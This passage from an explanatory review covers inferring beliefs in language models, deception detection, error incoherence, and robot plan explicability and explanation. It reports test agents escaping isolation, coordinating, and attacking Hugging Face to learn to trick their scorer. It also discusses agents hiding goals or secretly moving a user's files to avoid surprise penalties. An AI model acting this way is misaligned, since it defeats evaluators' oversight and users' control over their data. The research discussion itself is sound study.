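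They took this condition from Yamin and colleagues, along with a second one, that the belief should reflect all the information about the patient that affects the model's decision. If, among patients with an inferred belief of 0.2, those the model decided to screen turned out to be ill more often than the rest, the model must have used some information that the belief didn't reflect. For the strongest models, such remaining links between decision and truth averaged less than 5% on Smolin and Wilder's scale.

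### Strong models and weak ones

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They estimated each model's thresholds from most of the cases and kept a fifth of the cases for testing. For each test case, they inferred the hidden belief from the three probability answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred the belief from the decisions alone and used it to predict the probability answers.

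The predictions were scored by how often they correctly ordered two cases that a model had answered differently, so guessing would score 0.5. The highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. The weaker models scored much lower. Their decisions depended only loosely on the inferred belief, while the strongest models came close to acting on a fixed threshold. Adding a second hidden number, or allowing more complicated curves between belief and action, did not noticeably improve the predictions.

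In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder left out one of the three wordings or one of the three domains when estimating the link between belief and action, then predicted the omitted decisions. Predictions for the most capable models stayed highly accurate even when both the wording and the domain were new. An observer who had inferred such a model's belief about the player could therefore use how it screened patients and judged experiments to predict its bets on werewolves, without ever having seen it bet. Predictions for the weaker models became considerably less accurate.

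Asking a strong model for a probability also worked well. For the best models, the stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Yamin and colleagues had found that models are poor at describing how they weigh their mistakes, so people may learn more by asking them what they believe instead.

### How coherent a believer has to be

A model might give an event a probability of 60% but turn down a bet that would win it two points if the event happens and lose it one if it doesn't. By its own estimate, the bet would gain it 0.8 points on average. Researchers have found that models' probabilities break the laws of probability, that their choices vary with the wording of a problem, and that their actions don't fit their stated beliefs. If having beliefs required perfect coherence, any of these findings would show that the models had none.

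Smolin and Wilder point out that people are incoherent in the same ways as language models. An interpretationist requires only enough coherence for prediction. If a model reliably turns down bets whenever its estimate is below 70%, an observer can still predict what it will do, even though it forgoes points. Weaker models behaved somewhat like this, often needing a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision worded another way. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models have degrees of belief that aren't held directly as probabilities. The differences between wordings largely disappeared in the strongest models.

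The test doesn't require beliefs to be true, either. A model that overestimated every patient's risk could do well on it.

All the questions had two possible answers, and each called for a single decision, so the results don't show that beliefs would predict an agent's behaviour over days of work. The test also has little to do with desires, because 12 of the 13 decision prompts told the model which threshold to use or what the payoffs were. A model could therefore do well by reaching a similar estimate each time and following instructions. Smolin and Wilder also kept only cases in which all 16 answers were in a readable form, which left 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

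Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. A simple calculator that estimated the risk of kidney disease and compared it with a threshold would score nearly perfectly on the medical cases. An interpretationist can say that the calculator has a very limited belief about the patient. Someone who finds that absurd has a reason to require more than prediction for belief, such as the right kind of internal state.

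### The model, the conversation or the character

It is also unclear whether the beliefs belong to the trained model, to a single conversation with it, or to a character it adopts. Smolin and Wilder treat this partly as a question of how far a belief inferred in one context helps predict what the model does in another.

Two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reasoned about 30 cases in each domain. For every case, each model wrote five separate lines of reasoning and gave five probabilities after each one. About half the variation in a model's probabilities for a case came from which line of reasoning it had followed. For example, a model might answer 20% and 40% after one line of reasoning about a suspected werewolf, and 40% and 60% after another. Its average would rise from 30% to 50% even though nothing about the game had changed.

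A model's answers after one line of reasoning helped to predict its decisions after another, but answers from the same line usually predicted those decisions better. An observer can therefore get some idea of what a model will believe today from what it concluded in yesterday's conversation, but she would learn more by reading today's.

This matters when people accuse a model of lying. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve something. To label an example correctly, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do. Suppose a model says in one conversation that a bridge is closed and in another, after reading a prompt that says it has reopened, that it is open. The answers conflict, but the model may believe the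 prompt. Smith and colleagues found that prompts do sometimes appear to change a model's beliefs, so an apparent lie may be better understood as an honest answer.

Role-play causes a similar problem. Most chatbots act as honest assistants by default, so researchers who need examples of deception often put a model in a fictional situation that encourages it. If the model then lies, it may intend to mislead someone, or it may only be playing the dishonest character that the prompt seemed to call for. An actor who says he has poisoned the king doesn't believe it, but the audience can predict his next lines by supposing that he does.

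Even outside fiction, behaviour may mislead without any plan to mislead. Smith and colleagues compare a poker player who bluffs with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, that suggests a habit more than an attempt to change what the owner thinks. Similarly, a model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything in particular.

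Smith and colleagues recommend testing an attributed belief by changing the model's situation in small ways and checking whether its behaviour changes as the belief would predict. But they think it is difficult to decide which beliefs and goals to attribute to current models, and that there may be no definite answer.

### When a reason is the wrong kind of explanation

In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026), Browning and Theunissen compare the strange behaviour of otherwise impressive language models to a problem that social scientists have long faced in studying other cultures. A visitor who finds a custom irrational may not know the beliefs behind it, but it would be a mistake to assume that every strange act has a good reason, because the visitor may then miss a simpler explanation. Browning and Theunissen favour the pragmatic and pluralist approaches that social scientists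 developed in response, which allow more than one kind of explanation. They argue that these approaches also help people judge when to call behaviour irrational and explain it in non-rational terms.

Smolin and Wilder note that someone could rationalize the weaker models' reluctance to bet as an aversion to risk. It might instead be a reaction to the word "bet", which would explain the refusals without giving a reason for them. An observer could test this by offering the same gamble without the word. A risk-averse model should still refuse, while one that had reacted to the word might accept.

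Looking for a reason is harder still when a model does something different every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is of this kind. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question and split the error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. They define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

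error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

Error-incoherence is 0 for a model that makes the same mistake every time and 1 for a model whose mistakes follow no pattern. Suppose a model's code has to pass one test, with a pass scored as 1 and a failure as 0. If it passes one time in ten, its average is 0.1, which is 0.9 short of the target, so its squared bias is 0.81. Its variance is 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 0.09/(0.81 + 0.09), or 0.1. A model that passes nine times in ten has a squared bias of 0.01 and the same variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. The second model is much better despite its higher error-incoherence, and trying again will usually fix its mistakes but will seldom fix the first model's.

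Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all of which are now old, on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In every setting, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This wasn't only because hard questions take longer. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were substantially more incoherent, even though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

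Larger models did not always make more consistent mistakes. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend there was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced error-incoherence, but an agent can't do this with actions it is unable to undo. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. If squared bias and variance started out equal, averaging 32 answers would cut error-incoherence from 0.5 to about 0.03.

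Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. For instance, Sonnet 4 responded differently almost every time it was asked about being disconnected, so one could not infer a stable wish to stay switched on from a single response.

However, an observer can't infer a model's beliefs or goals directly from whether its errors are consistent. A model that always picks the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a false belief about chemistry, not a goal of getting it wrong. A model that makes inconsistent errors could still be acting sensibly on a different belief each time, since its estimate can depend heavily on the line of reasoning it happens to follow. Attributing a belief to it might then help to predict the rest of one conversation but be of little use in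 predicting the next. Hägele and colleagues also warn that if developers train models towards a badly chosen objective, consistent errors could come to outweigh inconsistent ones as the models improve.

### A motive inferred from records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents' behaviour for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they found that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to their tasks, which would have been the natural guess.

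This motive makes sense only if the agents held a false belief. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they already had a way to produce the right answers by cheating. But they thought the scorer would also check how they got the answers and fail them for cheating. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check. An observer who assumed the agents knew there was no check wouldn't understand why they didn't just submit the answers.

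The agents' actions also fit the belief. Some warned newcomers not to look at answers obtained by cheating, in case seeing them led to disqualification. One agent gave up a plan to tamper with the scoring because it estimated that the plan had less than a 5% chance of helping and more than a 10% chance of ruining its task. Other agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Someone who thought each agent cared only about its own score might not have predicted this. Some of the agents who took this risk had less to lose because they believed they were already disqualified.

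The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. In a short summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents' most common written reason for joining the attack was to learn how to trick the scorer. Other reasons included finding solutions to particular tasks and getting hold of shared infrastructure or credentials. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. These findings depend on what the agents wrote, which may not be what caused their actions.

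Wijk and colleagues present their answers as preliminary. They had six days at OpenAI and far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse it. Those agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, which may have made the motives look better than they were. The analysing agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the activity under investigation, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

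The records are also consistent with a less calculated motive. OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in some cases, according to one of its researchers, so some may have treated their peers' requests as instructions. Rerunning the test with agents that knew the scorer checked only the answer could help separate the two explanations. If the false belief drove the attack, these agents should submit their answers and leave the scorer alone, but if the agents were following requests, they might still join in. The investigators couldn't try this on the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

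## Choosing actions that an observer expects or can read

The METR investigators had to work out the agents' motives after the attack. An agent can make this easier for people if it considers, before acting, how each option will look to them. To do this, it needs its own model of the task, which it would use anyway, and a second model that estimates what the observer assumes about the agent.

*Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a robot that has to darken a bright room. It can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs may take the least effort. Someone who doesn't know about this trouble would be baffled, and a robot that planned only with its own model could not anticipate their confusion.

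### Three properties of a plan

By 2018, researchers were using words such as "explicable", "legible", "predictable" and "transparent" in overlapping and sometimes conflicting ways. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, sorted them by what the observer already knows. If she knows the agent's goal, explicability is how closely its behaviour matches what she expects, and predictability is how well she can tell what it will do next. If she doesn't know the goal, legibility is how well the agent's behaviour reveals it.

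They illustrate the differences with a robot that crosses a grid of cells and can't go backwards. In the first grid, the robot may be heading for any of three cells. One path leaves all three likely at first, while a legible path reveals the goal with its first step.

In the second grid, the observer knows the goal and expects the robot to go straight to it. But the robot's arm sticks out and might hit the wall, so another path may be better. To an observer who doesn't know about the arm, this path is inexplicable. It is still predictable, because once the robot has started along it, she can tell what the rest of the path will be.

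In the third grid, several paths are equally good, so all of them are explicable. One of them is also predictable, because after its first step there is only one way to finish. After the first step of any other path, the observer is left with two possible ways to finish.

The delivery robot's routes can differ in the same way. Suppose the short route splits after the first junction into two lanes of equal length, while the long route doesn't split. The observer expects the short route but can't tell which lane the robot will use. If the robot takes the long route, she is surprised at the depot gate, but from then on she knows exactly where it will go. A cyclist who has to share the road with the robot might prefer the long route for that reason.

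### How a path reveals its goal

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) showed in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that moving as an observer expects can conflict with making intentions clear, although people tend to assume that the two go together. They call motion "predictable" if it matches what an observer would expect if she knew the goal, which is closer to explicability as defined above. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare the difference to handwriting, which is legible when we make an effort for a reader but is not expected to be that neat in our diaries.

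Their observer reasons by inverse planning. For each possible goal G, she considers how much effort the path so far would have wasted if the robot were heading there:

P(G | path so far) ∝ e^(−waste) × P(G)

The waste is the cost of the path so far, plus the lowest cost of reaching G from here, minus the lowest cost of reaching G from the start. Suppose the delivery robot is equally likely to be going to the office or to a clinic, and cost is measured in minutes. The robot has swung away from the clinic, wasting one minute if it is going to the office and three if it is going to the clinic. The odds in favour of the office are e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1, so the observer gives the office a probability of 0.88.

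Legibility is the probability she gives to the true goal G*, averaged over the whole movement:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t), which could be the time remaining, is larger for early moments, when the information is most useful. Suppose a direct path to the office takes the observer's probability that the office is the goal to 50%, 50%, 60% and 100% after four stretches, and a path with a bend takes it to 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the direct path scores 0.57 and the bent one 0.80.

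To find a legible path, Dragan and Srinivasa's program starts with the direct one and adjusts it repeatedly to raise the score. The resulting path swings out on the side away from the other goal. Animators exaggerate movements for the same reason, but the program does so without being explicitly instructed to. The closer the goals are to each other, the more the program has to exaggerate. If three goals are in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is the direct path, since any swing would point to one of the others.

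The score has a serious flaw, because it depends only on how the waste for one goal compares with the waste for another. Suppose a path has wasted 30 minutes if the robot is going to the office, or 35 if it is going to the clinic. The score gives the office a probability of more than 99%, but a real observer would probably have decided that the robot was broken. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited how inefficient the path could be overall, and let the program make the path more legible only within that limit.

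### Experiments with moving arms and dots

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test whether expected and legible motion differ in practice. They watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects that were close together. Each character reached either directly or along a path that bent away from the other object. Some participants knew the goal, drew the path they expected, and then rated from 1 to 7 how well each video matched it. Others didn't know the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew it.

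The direct movements matched expectations better, by an average of 0.8 points. The bent movements scored higher on a combined measure of how quickly and accurately people guessed the goal, averaging 6.75 against 5.73. Random guessing would have scored 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant, but each accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the scores.

HERB was an exception, because its direct movement matched expectations no better than its bent one. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, all five imagined something different. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above.

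A second experiment tested the limit on exaggeration with seven versions of the dot's path, from direct to extremely exaggerated, and responses from 297 people. Legibility rose until the fourth version and then levelled off, although Dragan and Srinivasa had expected it to fall. They noticed that people who saw the most exaggerated path had mostly answered either straight away or at the end, so they showed 90 more people only the first half of a path. Those who saw the fourth version were more confident and more often right than those who saw the direct path or the most extreme one. People who saw the extreme version were also more inclined to believe that the dot was going to neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, likewise reported that motion beyond the limit confused people.

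Working with a robot is very different from guessing the goal of a dot on a screen. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, also tested people on a physical task shared with a robot, and the results suggested that both kinds of motion improved performance and increased trust or comfort. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites other studies in which legible motion made people feel safer and more comfortable. Several methods have had less realistic tests, however. Researchers evaluated some without users and others only in uncluttered scenes (*Through the Clutter*, 2024).

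Someone walking towards a robot in a corridor may need to know which side it will pass on more than where it is going. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) sets out to test whether robots that signal their passing side are easier to walk past than robots that signal their destination. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) applies legible motion to a robot arm that a person helps to steer. The arm's motion shows which of two nearby objects the robot has inferred the person wants. Fifteen people tried this on a real arm.

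### Learning what people expect from a plan

For simple movements, a designer can often assume that people expect a short path. She has no such rule for a plan with many steps, such as tidying a kitchen. Zhang and colleagues proposed that a robot should choose the plan π that minimises

cost(π) + α × dist(π, π*)

Here π* is the plan the observer expects, dist measures how far π is from it, and α is the weight the designers give that distance. The cost comes from the robot's own model. π* is harder to determine because it exists only in the observer's head.

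Zhang and colleagues had people label plans. A person follows a plan one action at a time and names the task each action seems to serve, leaving the label empty if she can't name one. The plan's explicability is the share of its actions that have a label.

Their example is a rover that has to put something in a storage area and observe two locations. It drives to a box and loads it, and the person watching labels both actions "collect". She now expects it to drive to the nearby storage area, but it goes to another cell. One of the locations to observe is near that cell, so she labels the action "observe". Then the rover drives straight back, which serves no task she can think of. Three of the four actions have labels, so the plan so far scores 0.75.

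A statistical model learns from many such examples to predict how people would label a new plan, so the robot can score its options before it acts. Zhang and colleagues tested this method in a simulation and with people and physical robots, and present the results as evidence that it works.

But the third action received the highest score even though the person had expected something else. Chakraborti and colleagues object that an observer can label an action without having expected it. The labels come closer to measuring the rationalizability of each action, because they record whether the observer could find a goal that the action served. They may also reflect her preferences. If someone objects to a robot vacuuming while she is asleep, it is hard to tell whether the robot has violated her expectations or her preferences.

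### The price of meeting expectations

The delivery robot can use the same formula to choose its route. The observer thinks a blockage is unlikely and expects the short route, but the robot estimates that the short route takes 20 minutes on average and the long one 16. Suppose the distance in the formula is 0 for the route she expects and 1 for any other. The short route then scores 20 and the long one 16 + α. The robot should take the short route if α is more than 4, that is, if its designers would accept a delay of more than four minutes to avoid surprising her once.

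The time the robot loses by meeting her expectations depends on how far apart the two estimates are. If the robot puts the chance of a blockage at p, it loses 20p − 6 minutes, which is one minute when p is 0.35 and 12 when p is 0.9. The loss is therefore largest when the robot is most confident of a blockage and so has the strongest reason to do something she doesn't expect.

A distance of 0 or 1 treats all surprises alike. The designers could instead measure how wasteful a route looks to the observer. She estimates that the short route takes 12 minutes, so the long route looks four minutes too slow, and the route that always takes 31 minutes looks 19 minutes too slow. The long route then scores 16 + 4α, and the robot should conform only if α is more than 1, meaning that a minute of apparent waste matters more than a minute of real delay.

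Chakraborti and colleagues also suspect that people will need explicable behaviour less as they get used to an agent's quirks. Suppose a customer finds the robot's first detour as bad as an eight-minute delay, and each further one half as bad as the one before. After four mornings, the detours have been as bad as a 15-minute delay, while the short route would have added 16 minutes. After 20 mornings, the detours still amount to less than 16 minutes, but the short route would have added 80. A robot that will meet a customer only once therefore has a much better reason to do what she expects than one that delivers to her every day. If the robot can tell her about the roadworks, it may not have to choose between the faster route and the one she expects.

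### When none of the observer's explanations fits

Explicability assumes an observer with a single model of the agent, which may be wrong, while legibility assumes an observer who has several models and is certain that one of them is right. Since a real person may have several kinds of uncertainty at once, *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) combines all three properties in one calculation.

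Their observer has a set of models of the agent, each with a probability, and updates these by Bayes' rule as she watches. The set includes a special model, M₀, which stands for the possibility that none of her other models is right. Under M₀, every behaviour is equally likely, as if the agent were acting at random. She gives it a low probability to begin with. The three properties are then proportional to the following:

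- Explicability: 1 − P(M₀ | behaviour so far)
- Legibility: P(the agent's true goal | behaviour so far), counting only the models other than M₀
- Predictability: P(what the agent will do next | behaviour so far)

To see the effect of M₀, suppose the delivery robot can set off along ten paths. The observer assigns a probability of 0.475 to the robot going to the office, 0.475 to it going to the clinic, and 0.05 to M₀. The table compares three of the ten paths.

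| Path | Chance if going to office | Chance if going to clinic | Chance under M₀ | P(office) without M₀ | P(office) with M₀ | P(M₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 55% | 54% | 1% |
| Slight bend | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 91% | 87% | 5% |
| Enormous loop | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 99% | 9% | 91% |

Without M₀, the enormous loop is the most legible path, because it is even less likely for a robot going to the clinic than for one going to the office. Adding M₀ makes the slight bend the most legible, because the loop now leads the observer to stop believing either explanation. M₀ therefore works much like Dragan and Srinivasa's limit on cost, but its effect grows gradually as the behaviour gets stranger.

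The older definitions of legibility and explicability are special cases. If the observer gives M₀ a probability of zero, the result is legibility as Dragan and colleagues defined it. If she has only M₀ and one other model, and judges the whole plan at the end, the result is explicability measured as the distance between the agent's plan and the one she expects.

Sreedharan and colleagues draw three conclusions from this account. They had tested these conclusions in an earlier version, *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020). The first is that a plan is more surprising if the agent has passed up more good alternatives. Participants rated how surprising the same kind of detour was on two maps, on a scale where 10 was completely surprising. The 22 people who had understood the task gave it an average of 8.2 on the map with more ways to reach the goal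 and 7.6 on the other.

Behaviour can make sense without revealing its goal. People who saw a path that fitted two goals were about as surprised as people who saw one that fitted a single goal, with average surprise ratings of 2.2 and 1.9 out of 7. With only about 30 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

A plan that nobody can make sense of can't reveal a goal. Participants knew that a robot in an office might be fetching coffee, fetching mail or doing something else. One path went so far to the side that the robot could no longer reach the mail, so by the older definition it clearly showed that the robot was fetching coffee. But 27 of 30 people said the robot was fetching neither. When it took a more ordinary path to the coffee, 28 of 31 people identified the goal. The map also showed a plant and a rubbish bin, so some of those 27 may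 have made sense of the unusual path by assuming that the robot was heading for one of these.

### Observers who differ and observers who can't keep up

All these calculations need a model of the observer, and the agent's model may be poor. An agent can learn one from many people's labels, but Chakraborti and colleagues doubt that such a model is much use with an individual. People can expect different things even in the same situation, as did the five people who saw the same robot and table but imagined HERB reaching in five different ways.

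Two people may also expect the robot to take different routes. A depot worker who passes the roadworks every day puts the chance of a blockage at 0.5 and expects the long route, while the customer puts it at 0.1 and expects the short one. Either route will surprise one of them, so the robot's designers have to decide whose surprise matters more.

Most of the work that Chakraborti and colleagues surveyed also assumed that the observer plans perfectly. If a robot has 20 parcels to deliver, the best order may look random to an observer who would have gone to the nearest address each time. She has the same map and knows the goal, but she can't work out the best order. The robot would have to plan as badly as she does to look sensible to her. Some researchers allow for this by assuming that she thinks better plans are only somewhat more likely than worse ones, using the same formula as Baker and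 colleagues.

People can learn what to expect from a robot, but in preliminary work, Dragan and Srinivasa found that practice helped with one natural kind of motion and had severe limits with less natural ones. People may also discover that the robot is signalling. A customer who knows that the robot exaggerates its turns for her benefit will forgive a wide one. But she then has to think about what the robot believes she believes, and Sreedharan and colleagues left this reasoning out of their account.

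### Using the same calculation to hide a goal

An agent that can work out which path reveals its goal can also work out which path hides it. It can minimise the probability that the observer assigns to its actual goal, or keep her as uncertain as possible between several goals. A robot that carries medicines might do this so that thieves can't tell which door to wait at. The observer can't tell from the behaviour alone whether the agent is leading her to a true conclusion or a false one.

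Keeping a goal secret is harder if an opponent has a copy of the planner. Suppose the medicine robot takes a path that fits both the clinic and the school. The thief can run the planner with each goal and see which one produces that path. Chakraborti and colleagues call a planner secure only if it would produce the same visible behaviour for either goal.

Even well-meant explicable behaviour can mislead. If the delivery robot takes the short route to avoid surprising the customer, it confirms her mistaken belief that it expects a clear road. Sreedharan and colleagues say one could call this a white lie. They suggest a milder version, in which the agent considers only plans that are best by its own model and picks the one closest to what the observer expects. If the delivery robot had two 16-minute routes, it could take the less surprising one and lose no time. They describe this as a lie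 by omission, because the customer would still be wrong about the roadworks. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, doubt whether people want AI agents to tell white lies.

Chakraborti and colleagues note that a plan remains explicable if the observer can't see its unexpected actions, so an agent can also avoid surprising people by hiding those actions. This would matter a great deal for a language-model agent that runs commands on a computer. Suppose a user asks it to free up disk space. She expects it to delete temporary files, but it could free more by moving her old photographs to another server. If its developers penalise it for surprising users, but base the penalty only on what users see, it can avoid the penalty either by leaving the photographs alone or by moving them without telling her. To tell the difference, the developers would have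 to check the full record of its commands. They could also require it to list the files before it touches them, so that she could predict what it does next, even where she would have chosen differently.

### Moves that people do not expect

Restricting a system to actions that people expect can also rule out its best ones. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game, it put a stone where the professional commentators didn't expect one. Some of them at first took the move for a mistake, but AlphaGo went on to win the game.

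Part of AlphaGo worked something like an observer's model. It had learned from human games to predict where a person would play, and it gave this move a chance of about one in 10,000. AlphaGo used such predictions to decide which moves to examine first, but its search then rated the unlikely move highly enough to play it. If its designers had ruled out every move with a chance below one in 1,000, AlphaGo would have had to play a different one. It is unclear whether it would then have lost the game, since it won four of the five games in the match and may have had other good moves.

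The commentators came to appreciate the move as the game went on. More generally, Chakraborti and colleagues write that a plan can look inexplicable after a few actions and explicable after a few more. A penalty for surprise at every step would rule out such plans, while a penalty applied only to the finished plan might allow them. A pedestrian in front of a delivery robot may not have as much time as people watching a game to make sense of a surprising action.

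Some chess programs aim for the moves that people would make instead of the best moves. Maia, which came out in 2020, has several versions, each trained on online games between players of a particular strength. Each version predicts what a player of that strength would do, and at best it is right about half the time. This makes Maia a more natural practice partner than a program that always looks for the best move. It could also help a teacher see which mistakes a student is likely to make, but the drawback is that Maia copies those mistakes in its own play.

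An agent that plays like a person may still not do what people expect. A grandmaster playing a powerful chess program expects strong moves, and a beginner's blunder would puzzle her more than a brilliant sacrifice. Some of HERB's observers also didn't expect it to reach like a human. People's expectations of a machine also change with experience. Professional Go players studied AlphaGo's games and adopted some of its ideas, which they couldn't have done if it had played only moves they already knew.

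## Explaining actions and the risk of invented reasons

The delivery robot can take the slower route the customer expects, so that she isn't surprised. It can also take the faster route and tell her about the roadworks, which changes her model of the robot instead of the robot's behaviour.

Planning programs have long been able to explain their plans to specialists, usually by showing that a plan is correct and efficient according to the program's own model. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) calls this a soliloquy. Such an explanation may help an engineer who knows the program well. But a customer told that a longer route has the lowest expected time will disagree, because her own model predicts that another route is faster.

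### Correcting the observer's model

Chakraborti and colleagues treat explanation as model reconciliation. The robot compares its own model of the task with the observer's, then looks for the smallest set of corrections that would make its plan the best one in her model too. If C(π, M) is the cost of a plan π according to a model M, and M′ is her model after the corrections, the robot's plan π* has to satisfy

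C(π*, M′) = min C(π, M′), over every plan π

Each correction must bring her model closer to the robot's. The robot can therefore leave things out, but it can't make them up.

Suppose the customer's model differs from the delivery robot's in three places. She puts the chance of a blockage at 0.1 instead of 0.5, thinks the battery lasts six hours instead of four, and doesn't know that the robot has a horn. The robot considers the corrections one at a time. If she learned only about the battery or the horn, she would still expect the short route to take 12 minutes and the long one 16, so the detour would still look wasteful. Correcting the chance of a blockage would raise her estimate for the short route to 20 minutes and make the detour the best plan. That correction is enough, so the robot doesn't mention the battery or the horn.

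Chakraborti and colleagues also allow the customer to dispute a correction. If she knows that the roadworks ended yesterday, the robot's model needs correcting instead of hers.

One example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this expects it to pick up a block, drive and put the block down, and wonders why it tucks in its arm first. Telling her that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain this. But the explanation fails if she later learns that driving also requires a low torso. She will then expect Fetch to crouch as a separate step, because she doesn't know that tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. An explanation that holds up whatever else she learns has to tell her both that driving requires a low torso and that tucking in the arm lowers the torso.

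Small explanations can be slow to find. In simulated block-stacking problems where the two models differed in ten places, the smallest explanations contained two or three corrections, and those that would still hold after later discoveries contained three to five. In a timing test, the search took 2 to 19 seconds when the models differed in three places and 48 seconds to almost two hours when they differed in ten. Each extra difference doubles the number of possible sets of corrections.

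There can also be several smallest explanations. Suppose the robot expects a blockage half the time and has a rule against crossing the tram tracks on the short route. Either fact alone would make the detour the best plan in the customer's model. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), users value such equivalent corrections differently. This customer might care more about the permanent rule against crossing the tracks than about a blockage from this month's roadworks.

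Another approach lets the customer choose the comparison. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), users ask why the planner didn't do something else, and the planner turns the question into an extra constraint on the problem. If the customer asked "Why not the short route?", the delivery robot could plan a trip that way and report that it would take 20 minutes on average.

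### A test in a collapsed building

In a follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tried the method on people in a mock search-and-rescue task. A robot inside a damaged building has an up-to-date map, while its commander outside has one from before the disaster. Since then, rubble has blocked some paths and others have opened.

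In the first experiment, 22 people took the robot's place and explained 12 routes by marking changes on the commander's map. Twelve participants could give as much information as they liked, and mostly marked every difference. The other ten had to use as little information as possible, and mostly gave the smallest sufficient set of corrections, as the algorithm does. Participants were more confident that the corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some added comparisons with other routes the commander might have expected.

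Some participants also left out corrections that the commander could work out for herself. If she has seen the robot drive through a corridor that is blocked on her map, she can conclude the rubble is gone. So a robot may have less to explain after acting than beforehand.

In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander. They judged whether each of 12 routes was the best possible or merely good enough, gaining 50 points for a right answer and losing 20 for a wrong one. They lost five points for requesting an explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues report that those who asked for explanations overwhelmingly judged correctly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because whenever the robot gave a complete explanation of its own best route, the right answer was "best possible," so someone who simply trusted the robot would also have been right. Participants also judged correctly when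 an explanation showed only that a route was passable, which is stronger evidence because blind trust would have led to the wrong answer.

The experiment also shows that a robot can take lower-cost routes if it explains itself. Its own best routes cost 5.5 on average and took an average of 2.5 corrections to explain. Routes that already looked best on the commander's map needed no corrections but cost 16. Compromise routes cost 8.5 and needed one correction. Participants paid for an explanation about a third of the time even when a route was the best on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and to the effort of checking a route.

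### Teaching chess to world champions

Model reconciliation assumes that people can find the best plan once their model is right. Correcting the model therefore doesn't help an observer whose model is already accurate, such as someone puzzled by the order in which the robot delivers its 20 parcels. In chess, both players can see the board and know the rules, so an expert baffled by a program's move needs to learn something harder to put in a message.

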